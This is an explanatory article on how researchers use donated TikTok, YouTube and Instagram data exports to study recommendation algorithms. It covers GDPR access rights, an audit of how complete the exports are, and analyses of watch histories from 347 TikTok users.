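# What watch, search and like histories reveal about how platforms personalise content

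## What platforms export and how a personal history becomes research data

TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and Google keep a dated record of what each user watches, searches for and likes, and they use it to choose what to show that user next. The software that makes these choices is called a recommender system, or recommendation algorithm, and tailoring its output to each user is called personalisation. The companies do not let outsiders inspect these systems, but in the European Union and some other places they must give users a copy of their personal data on request. Research papers call this copy a "data download package", but it is also known as a data export. It includes the user's watch, search and like histories, which are dated lists of items played, queries typed and items liked. When a user knowingly and voluntarily gives all or part of an export to researchers or journalists, this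 is called a data donation.

Data donation is a fairly new method. Hase, Ausloos and colleagues (2024), in *Fulfilling data access obligations*, gathered twelve donation projects, most of them run from Western Europe. The earliest collected Facebook exports in 2018 to look for behaviour related to depression. Later projects studied referendums, news, WhatsApp networks and Netflix viewing.

### The recommendation loop

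TikTok's main screen is the For You feed, a stream of videos selected by the company's algorithm. TikTok describes the selection in five steps. The system retrieves a large number of videos that have passed moderation. It estimates how likely the user is to like, share, comment on, finish or skip each one, and combines these estimates into a score. It sorts the videos by score. It then replaces some that are too similar, such as two with the same soundtrack. It also applies fixed rules at various points, for example to keep videos by users under 16 out of the feed. The system records whether the user watches or swipes, and uses that reaction in its next round of estimates. STRIPED's *Judicial Primer on Algorithmic Harms* (2026), a guide for courts from a public-health programme at Harvard, calls such systems "adaptive prediction loops".

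*Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) divides users' reactions into explicit and implicit signals. A like or a block is explicit because the user meant it as feedback. Watch time and skipping are implicit because the system infers interest from behaviour that the user may not have intended as feedback. Implicit signals vastly outnumber explicit ones. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of more than half a million videos.

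The score itself is usually a weighted sum of predicted reactions:

score = w₁ × P(finish) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Each P is the estimated probability that this user, at this moment, will react to this video in that way. The company sets the weights w. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only finished views and likes count, with weights of one and three. Video A has a 50% chance of being finished and a 2% chance of a like, so it scores 0.50 + 0.06 = 0.56. Video B has a 30% chance of being finished and a 10% chance of a like, so it scores 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 and ranks first. If the company reduces the weight of a like to one, A scores 0.52 and B scores 0.40, so A ranks first even though nothing about the user has changed.

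The probabilities also depend on other people's records, so the behaviour of strangers affects a user's feed. If two people have engaged with the same two videos and one of them has also engaged with a third, TikTok's system may predict that the other will engage with it too.

Outsiders can't easily see how strongly the loop can reinforce itself, but *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) uses data from inside one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform's system narrows billions of videos to several million candidates, scores them, and sends the top 10 to 20 to the user's phone. For a week in spring 2022, the platform added a small bonus to the scores of videos in which celebrities told viewers it was late and time to sleep. The bonus applied between 1 and 5 a.m. to a random 10% of users, and stopped for each user after one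 reminder appeared. In that group, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the bonus ended.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity material to detect that they liked it; the reminders produced the missing reactions, and the system then served more of the same. The random assignment makes the rise in use hard to dispute, while the explanation is a reasonable inference from changes in the mix of topics in people's feeds. The episode complicates the study of exports, because the history of a user in the boosted group might have contained one celebrity recommending sleep, followed by a growing number of other celebrities, with no trace of the bonus that caused the increase.

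### What stays hidden and what an export holds

Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, writes that nearly everything about these feeds except their final output is hidden from the public. Even that output is hard to study, because each user's feed appears only on that user's screen. The general design is public. Engineers at the large platforms publish papers on it, and Edelson also argues that different companies' systems closely resemble each other. But outsiders can't see which candidates were available for a particular feed, what score each received, what the weights were that day, or how the system had grouped the user with others. Since late 2022 TikTok has offered a "Why this video" button. According to the company's announcement (TikTok, 2022), it gives reasons such as the user's own interactions, but these are general categories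 that the user cannot check.

An export covers the stage after the platform has chosen content, when the user reacts to it. Wedel, Ohme and Araujo collected TikTok exports in 2023 for *Augmenting Data Download Packages* (2025). The files listed each watched video as a link and a time, and also included likes, favourites, searches, shares, comments, follows, blocks, private messages and logins. They held no scores or weights, and no list of the videos that narrowly missed selection. Fields and time limits differ between platforms and change often.

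Researchers need to distinguish exposure, which is what a platform showed a person, from consumption, which is what the person watched. On the Chinese platform, a typical user's feed runs through about 400 videos a day, and the user watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more. In feeds of this type, including TikTok's, every video fills the screen and starts by itself. A complete watch history is therefore close to a list of exposures, and most of its entries may be videos the user swiped away, so a researcher who treats it as a list of the user's tastes will overstate them. On YouTube's home page, the user picks from a page of thumbnails, and those the user doesn't click leave no entry in the watch history, which therefore omits most of what the site offered.

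### The right to a copy

In the EU, the legal basis is the right of access in Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It entitles people to a copy of their personal data and to information about how a company uses it, without having to give a reason. Article 12 requires the company to answer in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form.

The right to data portability, in Article 20, is narrower than the right of access. It covers only data that people have provided to a company and that the company processes automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. People can receive this data in a structured, machine-readable format and take it to another service. Donation studies rely on the right of access for the breadth of the data, but they need the machine-readable format just as much, because researchers cannot analyse a hundred thousand log entries from a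 printout.

How much a data export must contain is legally disputed. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes exports from Instagram, TikTok and YouTube as inconsistent and of questionable reliability.

### One history, from phone to dataset

Lena is an invented TikTok user, a student in Berlin who answers a call for volunteers. She follows the steps that Wedel and colleagues set up for their pilot study, with a few variations from other projects.

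A participant fills in a survey about herself and about what she thinks she sees on TikTok. The survey software gives her a code number, and instructions explain how to ask TikTok for her data as a JSON file, a text format that programs read easily. During the pilot, TikTok took up to three days to prepare the file. Studies lose people at this stage. Only 18 of the pilot's 42 recruits finished, although each stood to receive €20. Some projects try to make the process easier. In the TikTok campaign that AlgorithmWatch's *What does TikTok know about you?* describes, an app called DataSkop sent the request automatically and notified the user when the file was ready.

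Lena downloads the file. It holds far more than the study needs, including her name and private messages, so she does not send it to anyone yet. She follows a link in an email to Port, a web application that runs in her browser, and opens the file there. The program picks out the sections the researchers asked for and discards the rest, all on her device. Earlier designs had participants upload the whole file to a research server and relied on the researchers to delete what they did not need.

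Lena next consents to share her watch history, searches and likes, but not her comments. Studies differ in what they ask for and how much choice they give. Ur, Bryson and Jennings of the University of Chicago request watch history, search history and TikTok's list of the user's ad interests, with identifying details removed, in *Investigating Usage of TikTok for Information and Advice-Seeking*. The system in *Leveraging Rights of Data Subjects for Social Media Analysis* (2023) lets donors select the fields. DataSkop showed users charts of their own activity before asking whether they wanted to donate, which seems fairer. When Lena presses the button, the filtered file goes to the researchers under her code number so that they can match it with her survey.

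Part of what they receive looks like this (the entries are invented and the links shortened):

```
2026-09-14 22:41:07   …/video/7401…118
2026-09-14 22:41:10   …/video/7398…542
2026-09-14 22:41:52   …/video/7402…907
2026-09-14 22:58:30   …/video/7377…260
```

The times mark when each video began, so the gaps between them give a rough watch time. Lena left the first video after three seconds. She stayed on the second for 42 seconds, which could be most of a one-minute video or two plays of a 21-second one, because TikTok replays a video until the user swipes. The gap after the third is more than a quarter of an hour, so she probably put the phone down. Wedel and colleagues treat any gap over 105 seconds as the end of a session, a threshold earlier researchers derived from 347 TikTok exports. They discard the last video of each session because its watch time cannot be known.

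The lines contain no titles, creators or topics. They also don't show whether a video came from the For You feed or from the Following feed, which shows only accounts Lena follows. Wedel and colleagues could not tell the two feeds apart, so they could not be sure that their results concerned the algorithm. Nor do the lines show whether Lena was looking at the screen or had lent the phone to her brother. Small errors in handling the data can also ruin the timing. In the pilot, the filtering program scrambled the order of entries with identical times, and Wedel and colleagues had to drop 12,750 sessions, nearly half of the total.

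To find out what the videos were, the researchers have to collect metadata, such as descriptions, lengths and numbers of likes, and often the video files themselves. A program visits each link and copies what it finds. Some links no longer work because TikTok has removed the video or its creator has made it private. In the pilot, this happened to 1,821 of the 13,342 videos, about 14%. These losses are unlikely to be random, since videos that break the rules are among the most likely to disappear, and studies of harm often need those videos. The volume of data can also be hard to handle. *The Challenges of Working with TikTok Data Donations* (Bruns, 2026) reports a conference talk by Felicia Loecherbach on donations from about 100 Dutch adolescents, which came to 23 million activities and about nine terabytes of video.

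No team can watch that many videos, so a classifier sorts them. Wedel and colleagues wanted to separate "informative" videos from all others, and took their labels from a TikTok web page that groups videos by category. Their training set had 955 informative examples and 4,664 others. Existing neural networks turned 32 still frames, the soundtrack and the written description of each video into lists of numbers, and the classifier learned which combinations of numbers went with which label. TikTok does not define its categories, so the "informative" label means whatever the company means by it. From what Wedel and colleagues saw, that was mostly tips on technology, languages and money, and explanations of science and history.

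The pilot counted users as passively engaged with a video if they watched it for longer than their own median watch time, and as actively engaged if they liked, shared, commented on or favourited it. It then tested whether engagement with informative videos was associated with more such videos later, and whether users' survey answers matched their logs. Suppose Lena engaged with informative videos and more of them followed. Her history would be consistent with the algorithm responding to her, but also with her having begun to follow science accounts the week before an exam.

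### Other ways of watching a feed

Donation competes with several other methods, each of which catches something that exports miss.

| Method | What researchers obtain | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data donation | Months or years of real behaviour, recorded before the study began | Volunteers only; bare links; no view of the scoring |
| Test accounts | Full control: change one behaviour and compare the feeds | The behaviour is made up, and platforms may detect the accounts |
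| Browser extensions | What a page displays, including items nobody clicks | Mostly desktop use; nothing from before installation |
| Screen recording | The phone screen as the user saw it | Captures messages and notifications too; laborious to analyse |
| Official researcher interfaces | Public data on many videos and accounts | The company decides who gets access and what they can see |
| Internal company data | Scores, complete logs and randomised experiments | Needs the company's cooperation, usually on its terms |

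Test accounts, also called sock puppets, complement donated histories because researchers can give two accounts the same past and vary a single thing. Researchers can also run them in large numbers. Meßmer and Degeling describe an audit by Haroon and colleagues that ran 100,000 on YouTube, each trained on 100 videos of an assigned political leaning. But no one watches 100 randomly drawn partisan videos in a row, and the results apply to people only to the extent that the accounts behave like them.

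TikTok's official interface, the Research API, is the only collection tool that complies with the company's terms, according to *WhichTok?* (2026), a comparison of three such tools. TikTok opens it only to researchers in the United States and Europe, who may use the data only for the project described in their application. The API does not provide anyone's personal feed. *TikTok's Research API* (Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) used donated data to test whether the interface worked properly.

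Internal data would settle most of the questions that exports leave open, but access to it can come with limits. Luo and colleagues had internal data, but the platform designed the campaign, chose the bonus and never told them how large it was. They also had to withhold some summary statistics for confidentiality. A donor's export is a much poorer source, but its great advantage is that researchers need the donor's permission rather than the company's.

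### What donors give away

One objection to using watch histories as research data is that they are intimate. A month of videos about insulin pumps, about coming out to one's parents, or from one end of politics can reveal someone's health, sexuality or political views, even if they never typed a word. Automated tools make such inferences easy to draw. *A Pedagogically Demonstrative Model Visualizing the Pathway from Online Interactions* (Khan, Pennington and Knijnenburg, 2026) presents a teaching tool that feeds exported histories to a freely available language model on a university server. The model lists the interests it infers and scores each for how much it would reveal about someone's personal life, such as a health condition. Six people aged 15 to 19 tried the tool with one researcher's data, and one theme in their comments was how much ordinary behaviour can reveal. The pilot tested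 participants' understanding and did not check whether the inferences were true, but even a false inference about someone's health can do harm.

The file also contains data about people other than the donor. Private messages include text from people who did not agree to share it. Comments, follows and links to friends' videos also refer to other people, and a family tablet records several people's activity in one log.

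Researchers reply with the safeguards Lena met: filtering on her own device, a choice of fields, and a code number in place of her name. Ethics boards review the studies, and for minors like those in the Dutch project, a parent must also consent. Filtering works well for messages and addresses, which are in their own sections of the file and easy to remove. It does much less for the watch history, because researchers want the links, and what the links lead to is the sensitive part. Some of the Dutch donors had hundreds of thousands of links. As Bruns notes, participants can't easily spot what they would rather not share without titles or descriptions, and reading through so many entries would be a massive task anyway.

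So Lena agrees to hand over a list she cannot read, and the researchers add the metadata that makes it legible only after she has consented. Fetching the titles on her device beforehand would help a little, but there would still be more of them than anyone will read. Even under a code number, her history may identify her to anyone who knows the family if she has watched each of her own uploads a few times or liked everything her sister ever posted. Projects can reduce that risk by storing categories instead of links and deleting the originals, but they can then never recheck a classification. People with something in their history to protect have the best reason to refuse, so donated datasets may well have too few of the histories that studies of health or sexuality need most.

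## Are the exports complete? A test on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube

Donors can only share what the platform has put in the file, and many researchers who work with these files do not fully trust them. Karnam and colleagues cite a survey from a data-donation symposium in which 86% of researchers reported problems with exports, such as missing types of data or wrong timestamps. Checking such complaints requires an independent record of what a user did. Karnam and colleagues made one in late 2024 by running automated accounts and logging everything the accounts watched, and presented the results at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026.

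### What each export held

The researchers first compared the contents of the files. These differed considerably, even though all three companies offer short videos and are subject to the same law.

| In late 2024 | TikTok | YouTube | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watch history goes back | About six months, for some users longer | To the start of the account | Two weeks at most |
| Time of viewing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
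| Link to the video | Yes | Yes | No |
| Title | No | Yes | No |
| Creator | No | Yes, with a link | Yes |
| Advertisements | Mixed in, no label | Labelled | In a separate file |
| Likes | Link and time | Only in the wider Google export | Link, creator and time |
| Interests the platform has inferred | Yes | No | Yes |
| Time spent on the platform | No | No | No |
| Why an advertisement appeared | No | No | No |

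Researchers planning a study can easily overlook some of these gaps. If they ask donors for the YouTube file, they get no likes, but if they ask for the Google file, they also get login records and other personal details. Instagram gives a link for each liked post but not for each watched one, so researchers can look up what a user liked but not what else the user saw. According to *Data Types*, TikTok's list of exportable fields, comments come with a date and the text but no link to the video.

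YouTube's history can also be shorter than the table suggests. Each entry has a note saying that YouTube saved it because the user's watch-history setting was on, so a user who switched the setting off for a year would have a year-long gap. Donors can also pick the wrong download option. The Data Transfer Initiative's *Tiktok Video Browsing History*, a short guide to the file, reports that choosing only "Activity" in TikTok's download menu produced an export without the watch history, even though TikTok's documentation lists it there.

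All three apps show users how much time they spend on them, but the exports omit this. The closest information is a summary in TikTok's file that counts the videos a user has shared, commented on or watched to the end. According to the preprint by Karnam and colleagues, this summary covers the whole period since the user registered, so it cannot be matched to a six-month history.

### How the test worked

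Karnam and colleagues ran one account on each platform. Software controlled the mouse and keyboard of a desktop computer and recognised the like button on the screen. In each session it played 20 to 25 short videos for a random 15 to 60 seconds each and liked some of them at random. Each account completed nearly thirty sessions between October and December 2024, or roughly 600 to 750 videos per platform.

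Meanwhile the browser saved its network traffic in a log called a HAR file, which the researchers used as the ground truth. A video can appear in this log without having played, because short-video services load videos before the user reaches them. *SILC* (2026), a paper on delivering short videos more efficiently, notes that TikTok fetches the next four videos in its queue. The researchers then requested each account's export as any user would, and compared each session in the log with the export closest to it in time.

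Completeness is the share of logged events that the export contains. The audit measured it by counting: if the log has 22 videos for a session and the export also has 22, the session is complete. A count can't show whether they are the same 22 videos. For correctness, the audit therefore used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number of different items in the two sets together:

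J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the log contains videos 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the export contains 1, 2, 3 and 5. The counts match, but the log and export share only three of the five distinct videos, so their Jaccard similarity is 3/5, or 60%. Karnam and colleagues calculated this similarity for the times, for the videos or their creators, and for both together, matching times only to the minute. Since sets have no order, an export that swapped two videos within the same minute would still score 100%.

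The researchers tested consistency in two ways. To see whether one account's data stayed the same, they took four exports from it, a week apart on TikTok and Instagram and a month apart on YouTube, and checked how many entries from an earlier export were still in a later one. To see whether different users got the same amount of data, they paid 80 real users to donate their exports from all three platforms. They recruited them through Prolific, a site for online studies, with ten each from Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the UK, the United States, Brazil and India. The Indian users donated no TikTok exports because India bans the app.

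| Result | TikTok | YouTube | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logged videos found in the export | 100% | 99.5% | All from the home feed, none from Reels |
| Jaccard similarity, time and video together | 100% | 99.5% | 91% |
| Error in the recorded time | Up to 5 seconds | Up to 5 seconds | Up to a minute |
| Entries gone from a later export | None | Up to 13% | Up to 17% of likes |
| Length of real users' watch histories | Mostly about 180 or 455 days | No pattern | Mostly about 6 or 13 days |

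Instagram's 91% score understates how closely the two lists matched. Each mismatch counts against both lists, so about 95 of every 100 entries matched. The export identifies a watched video only by its creator's username, and some creators had changed their usernames or deleted their accounts. A researcher counting how often a user watches each creator would likewise count a creator who had changed usernames as two people.

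### Missing reels and vanishing entries

The missing reels are a much bigger problem. Reels is Instagram's full-screen stream of short videos, the part of the app most like TikTok. The export left out every reel the test account watched but kept the likes it gave them. If a user watches 200 reels and 20 home-feed videos and likes 12 of them, she likes about 5% of what she watches. Her export would list 12 likes but only 20 views, a rate of 60%. The test account used a desktop browser, and the audit did not check whether Instagram records reels watched in the phone app differently. If those reels are missing too, Instagram exports can't be used to compare its recommendations with TikTok's.

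YouTube's losses are harder to notice because they grow with time. Karnam and colleagues compared the first YouTube export with the third, taken two months later, and found that 12% of the entries in the first were missing from the third. Nearly 62% of the missing entries were advertisements, and the rest were videos that were no longer on the platform.

When deleted videos are missing from an export, the data can show a false trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man watches 100 conspiracy videos every month for a year, and that each month YouTube deletes 5% of those still online. When he requests his export, it contains only 54 of the 100 he watched a year ago (0.95¹² = 0.54), but nearly all of last month's. His viewing seems to have almost doubled when it never changed, and a researcher could easily conclude that the algorithm had been steering him towards more conspiracy videos.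 Ordinary videos disappear more slowly, so comparing them with conspiracy videos would make the false trend look more convincing. Counts of political advertisements would be distorted in the same way. Researchers can best guard against this by collecting exports repeatedly and keeping the old ones.

TikTok's exports lost nothing from one week to the next. A deleted video stays in the list as a link that no longer works, so researchers can count the videos they can't identify. *SILC* collected histories from 100 TikTok users containing 3.9 million different videos, but could get metadata for only 2.65 million (68%). This was a much larger loss than in the pilot by Wedel and colleagues. If a tenth of the 2.65 million were about dieting, the share in the whole set could be anywhere from 7% (if none of the missing videos were about dieting) to 39% (if all of them were). The true share is probably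 nearer 7%, but that is a guess because the missing videos can no longer be watched.

Some likes disappeared from Instagram's exports and later reappeared. The third export lacked 17% of the likes in the second, but the fourth lacked only 12% of them. The audit includes no explanation, but the owners of the liked posts may have deactivated their accounts and later returned. Whatever the cause, the absence of a like from one Instagram export is weak evidence that the user never gave it.

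### Six months for some, fifteen for others

The most awkward finding for research on TikTok was that volunteers' watch histories clustered around two lengths, about 180 days and about 455 days. Karnam and colleagues looked only at the 49 volunteers who had used TikTok for at least 450 days, so that newer accounts would not make the exports look incomplete. Search histories clustered around the same two lengths, but like histories showed no such clusters. Both lengths occurred among users in Germany and France, while users in the United States and Brazil got about 180 days.

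The two lengths look like two settings for how long TikTok keeps or releases the data, but the exports contain no explanation, and the audit could not establish which users get which length. Histories collected independently for *SILC* between November 2023 and September 2024 ran from 170 to 450 days, which suggests that the variation is real.

The contrast between countries is less certain, since the audit had at most ten people in each. If one in five Americans had the longer history, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 11% of the time. In the *SILC* sample, 72% of donors came from North America, so a uniform American limit seems a little doubtful. But a fifth of the donors were European, and all the long histories may have come from them.

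Differences in the length of users' histories distort comparisons of whether they ever saw something. Suppose every user has a 0.5% chance per day of being shown a video about self-harm. Over 180 days, 59% of users will have at least one in their history, and over 455 days, 90% will. In a study comparing Germans who had a mixture of long and short histories with Americans who had only short ones, German teenagers would appear more at risk, even though the only difference was the length of the histories. Researchers can avoid this by cutting every history to the most recent 180 days, but that discards 60% of each long one. They can also compare daily rates, but averaging over fifteen months may hide a change that a six-month average would show.

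The uneven limits can also undermine rules for including participants. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) took TikTok's limit to be 180 days for everyone. It accepted only histories with at least 90 days of activity, so that each participant had been active for at least half of the period. For someone with a 455-day history, 90 days is only a fifth of the period.

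On Instagram, even the same test account received between 6 and 13 days of watch history, depending on when the request was made. Someone who requests her data ten days after an election may not receive what she watched on election day. A study that compares one person's feeds on all three platforms can count on less than a week of overlapping data, however far back the YouTube history goes.

### How reliable is TikTok's export?

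Karnam and colleagues conclude that TikTok's exports are the most reliable of the three. Their test supports this for the events it covered, but it was narrow.

The audit used one TikTok account and about 700 videos, which is enough to rule out heavy random losses. If TikTok dropped one entry in a hundred, the chance of finding none missing would be under 0.1%, but if it dropped one in a thousand, the chance would be about 50%. A loss that small would hardly affect a study of topics. Losses that aren't random would matter more, and a single account is poorly suited to finding them. The account was also only a few weeks old when the test ended, so none of its entries were old enough for TikTok to have stopped providing them.

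The software also stayed on every video for at least 15 seconds, while real users swipe many away after two or three. The test therefore can't show whether TikTok records very short views. Researchers need to know this before they treat a watch history as a list of everything the feed displayed. Donated histories suggest that TikTok does record them. The donors in *SILC* averaged 332 videos a day, which would take 83 minutes at 15 seconds each. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) puts average use of TikTok at nearly an hour a day, so some of the recorded views were probably shorter. This is only a rough check, because the donors may have been heavier users than most. Researchers could easily run a better one by having an automated account swipe after one second, then two, and so on, and checking which videos appear in the export.

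The test also used a desktop browser, while most people use TikTok on a phone. The browser and the app may send the company different data, for instance when a phone loses its connection and the app plays videos it has already loaded. The 100% figure therefore applies only to the website until someone repeats the test on phones, which would take more work.

Each entry in TikTok's export contains only a date and a link, so few details could be wrong. YouTube's entries include a title, a creator and a label for advertisements, and for many studies a YouTube history with a few gaps would be more useful than a perfect TikTok one. Because TikTok's export does not label advertisements, anyone who treats every video in its watch history as a recommendation from the algorithm will include some advertisements.

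The histories also lack watch times and any sign of which feed a video came from, and a perfect score does not make up for that. *SILC* describes the histories as including watch length, but TikTok's own list of fields does not include it. The timestamp error of up to five seconds matters to researchers who estimate watch time from the gaps between entries. A constant error would leave the gaps correct, but if the error varies, one entry could be five seconds late and the next five seconds early, making the gap ten seconds too short. The median video in the *SILC* sample lasted 23 seconds, so an error of that size could make a finished video look abandoned. The audit gives the size of the error but not whether it varied.

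Finally, the test compared the export with the account's activity, not with TikTok's own records of that activity. Karnam and colleagues acknowledge that they could study only the data that platforms choose to share. TikTok may well have measured each view to a fraction of a second and left those measurements out of the export.

### What people make of the files

The audit also included a survey of 400 people, 100 each from Germany, France, Italy and Spain, who compared extracts from the three exports without being told which platform each came from. Participants preferred Instagram's file as a whole on all four qualities tested, with 63% finding it the most intelligible and 43% the most concise. They could not have known from reading it that it left out the reels. For watch and search histories, most people found YouTube's version the clearest. About 72% of participants had heard of the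 right of access before the survey, and 29% had used it. A fifth of the reasons people gave for using it were research studies, so these paid volunteers were probably more familiar with exports than the general public. Karnam and colleagues also found a tension between two of the GDPR's requirements, since people took "concise" to mean a selection of what mattered and "transparent" to mean everything.

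### Changes since the test

The audit describes the exports as they were at the end of 2024. In *Instagram adds watch history for Reels on Android and iOS*, Gülen (2025) reports that Instagram added a watch history for Reels to its app in October 2025. It shows the past 30 days by default, and users can delete entries. Instagram therefore keeps a record of the reels people watch for longer than the two weeks its exports covered, but the new feature in the app doesn't mean that the export now includes those reels.

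Meta's *Data Portability* (2026), in which Instagram's parent company logs changes to its export tool, lists no new types of data in the first half of 2026. It does record that Meta added weekly exports in June to the existing daily, monthly and yearly options. Recurring exports could help researchers work around Instagram's short histories. A volunteer who set up daily exports for three months would produce about ninety overlapping files, which could be joined into a continuous record. But the exports would have to start before the event the researchers wanted to study.

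TikTok updated its documentation of exportable fields on 4 June 2026 to match what it currently provides, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The entry doesn't list which fields were different. Up to the end of November, the log listed no other change to the export's contents that year, but TikTok warns that the log isn't exhaustive.

The American results may also be out of date because TikTok's operator in the United States has changed. Duong and Naidu (2026), in *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations*, describe how a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over on 23 January 2026 with its own terms and privacy policy. The audit does not show how much history the new operator gives its users.

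Platforms can also change the files without telling anyone, as the Australian Internet Observatory warns in its guide to exports. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026), a paper on software for donation studies, argues that this makes results harder to reproduce and forces researchers to keep adapting their tools. Researchers may also miss a change. TikTok notes in its documentation that a section may be empty or absent if the user has no data of that kind. If TikTok renamed the watch history, a filtering program that looked for the old name would find nothing, and the donor would appear never to have watched a video.

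## How much of a TikTok feed reflects past behaviour: histories from 347 users

In early 2022 researchers paid 347 TikTok users for exports of their data, which together listed 9.2 million video views. Two early papers on donated TikTok histories used this dataset. Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, measured how much people watched, finished and liked. Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, estimated that 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos in a user's feed reflected the user's earlier behaviour. The exports don't record why TikTok chose each video, so Vombatkere and colleagues inferred the reasons from similarities between videos, and their estimate depends on what they counted as similar.

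### The donors

The team recruited through Twitter and through Facebook advertisements aimed at adults in the United States. It paid $5 for a watch history and up to $15 more for other parts of the export and a survey. Despite the targeting, about half the donors lived in Africa and only a third in North or Central America. Zannettou and colleagues suspect that the payments appealed more to people in poorer countries. Some people also tried to get paid twice. The team compared every pair of histories and found 31 that were copies or near-copies of others.

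The system rejected histories of less than three months, so the data exclude people who tried TikTok for a few weeks and gave up. The accepted histories ran from July 2020 to February 2022, a longer period than TikTok's exports covered in late 2024, but they had gaps. Every donor's export was missing likes for the same two months, probably because of a fault in TikTok's logging. The team also failed to get metadata for about 17% of the 4.9 million different videos.

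### Inferring viewing time from timestamps

Zannettou and colleagues estimated viewing time from the gaps between video start times, as Wedel and colleagues later did. They divided each gap by the video's length and counted a result of 100% or more as watching to the end.

The 105-second limit for ending a session, which Wedel and colleagues reused, comes from this dataset. Zannettou and colleagues derived it by fitting two overlapping distributions to the gaps, one for ordinary viewing and one for breaks, and they left out the last video of each session. Suppose Lena, the invented student in Berlin, watches three videos one evening:

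| Video starts | Length | Gap to the next video | What Lena did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18:04:10 | 20 seconds | 12 seconds | Swiped after 12 seconds | 60% watched (correct) |
| 18:04:22 | 25 seconds | 90 seconds | Put the phone down after 5 seconds to answer the door | Watched to the end (wrong) |
| 18:05:52 | 170 seconds | 170 seconds | Watched to the end | Discarded as a break (wrong) |

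The 105-second limit misses shorter interruptions, which can only raise the share of videos that seem finished. Losing long videos probably mattered little in this dataset, since only about 1.5% of the gaps were over the limit and most videos lasted 35 seconds or less. The risk is greater in newer histories because TikTok raised its maximum length from three minutes to ten a week after the last view in the dataset. In their later study, Masood and colleagues discarded any view that lasted more than three times the video's length. That rule would handle all three of Lena's videos correctly, but it would also discard the view of a ten-second clip that someone liked enough to play four times.

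### More viewing and more likes, but no more finished videos

The median donor spent 27 minutes a day on TikTok and watched about 90 videos. A quarter of donors spent less than 14 minutes, and a quarter spent more than 48. These figures are slightly too low because they leave out the last video of every session.

Donors watched 45% of videos to the end. They stopped watching 24% before a fifth of the video had played, and 40% before the halfway point. No donor finished more than 65% of the videos in their history. In an interview with UW News (2024), co-author Franziska Roesner said donors finished 55% of videos, but in the paper 55% is the share they did not finish.

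To see how behaviour changed, Zannettou and colleagues lined up the histories by each donor's first day of activity, second day and so on, ignoring days without viewing.

| Average across donors | First day | After 120 active days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time on TikTok | 29 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Videos watched | 107 | Over 200 |
| Accounts followed | 40 | 350 |
| Share of videos from followed accounts | About 10% | About 10% |
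| Finished, from accounts not followed | About 45% | About 45% |
| Finished, from followed accounts | About 40% | About 40% |
| Liked, from accounts not followed | 6% | 12% |
| Liked, from followed accounts | 12% | 18% |

The extra time came from watching more videos, since the average time per video stayed at about 15 seconds. The share of videos that users finished stayed flat, even when Zannettou and colleagues counted a video as finished at the halfway point. The increases in time and likes fit with TikTok learning what people enjoyed, but in that case the share of finished videos should probably have risen too.

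The paper offers two explanations. It may be hard to predict whether someone will finish a short video. Or TikTok may deliberately mix in videos that people are likely to skip, because an uneven supply of good ones keeps them coming back, as in gambling. The histories can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. It is also possible that people with limited time become choosier as their feed improves, a more ordinary explanation that fits the histories and that the paper mentions as a limitation.

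The rise in use may partly reflect how the team selected donors. All of them were still active when they donated, and people who keep using an app are less likely to show declining use. Zannettou and colleagues found the same pattern among the 26% of donors who had 120 active days, so the rise did not come from lighter users dropping out of the average. But this check still left out people who had lost interest and left TikTok.

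The "first day" may also not have been a donor's first day on TikTok. Donors already followed 40 accounts on average by then, which suggests that at least some histories started well after the donor joined. The same doubt applies to the second paper, which describes the first thousand videos in a history as the user's first thousand on TikTok.

### Sorting videos into exploit and explore

Vombatkere and colleagues used the 220 donors whose histories contained at least a thousand recommendations. They arranged each person's first thousand videos in order, as a timeline, and looked for links between each video and what had come before. They classed videos with a link as exploit recommendations and the rest as explore recommendations. In machine learning, a system exploits when it uses the data it already has about a person, and explores when it tries something new to gather more.

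The paper lists 12 possible links, or features. Local features compare a video with the 50 before it, and global features look back over the whole timeline. To choose among them, Vombatkere and colleagues made shuffled timelines as a baseline. They took the videos at each position, for instance everyone's 300th, and dealt them out at random among the users. They then looked for features that matched often in the real timelines and rarely in the shuffled ones, and settled on seven. A video counted as exploit if it had any of the following:

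- the same creator as any of the last 50 videos
- the same creator as a video among the last 50 that the user had liked
- the same creator as a video among the last 50 that the user had watched to the end
- a hashtag in common with a video among the last 50 that the user had liked
- a hashtag in common with a video among the last 50 that the user had watched to the end
- a hashtag in common with any earlier video that the user had saved as a favourite
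- a link to an account that the user followed.

A video had to match only one of the rules. The rules about creators of liked and finished videos make no difference to the labels, because the first rule already covers every creator in the last 50 videos. The paper defines the last rule in two ways. In the text, the video must come from an account the user already follows, but in the table of features it only has to share a hashtag with an earlier video from such an account. The second version would produce many more matches.

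Before looking for matches, the researchers removed hashtags that creators add to almost everything, such as #fyp and #viral. They also grouped hashtags that people use in similar ways, so that #bieber and #belieber counted as the same.

The exploit fraction is the share of exploit videos in the window just before a given point:

exploit fraction = exploit videos in the window / number of videos in the window

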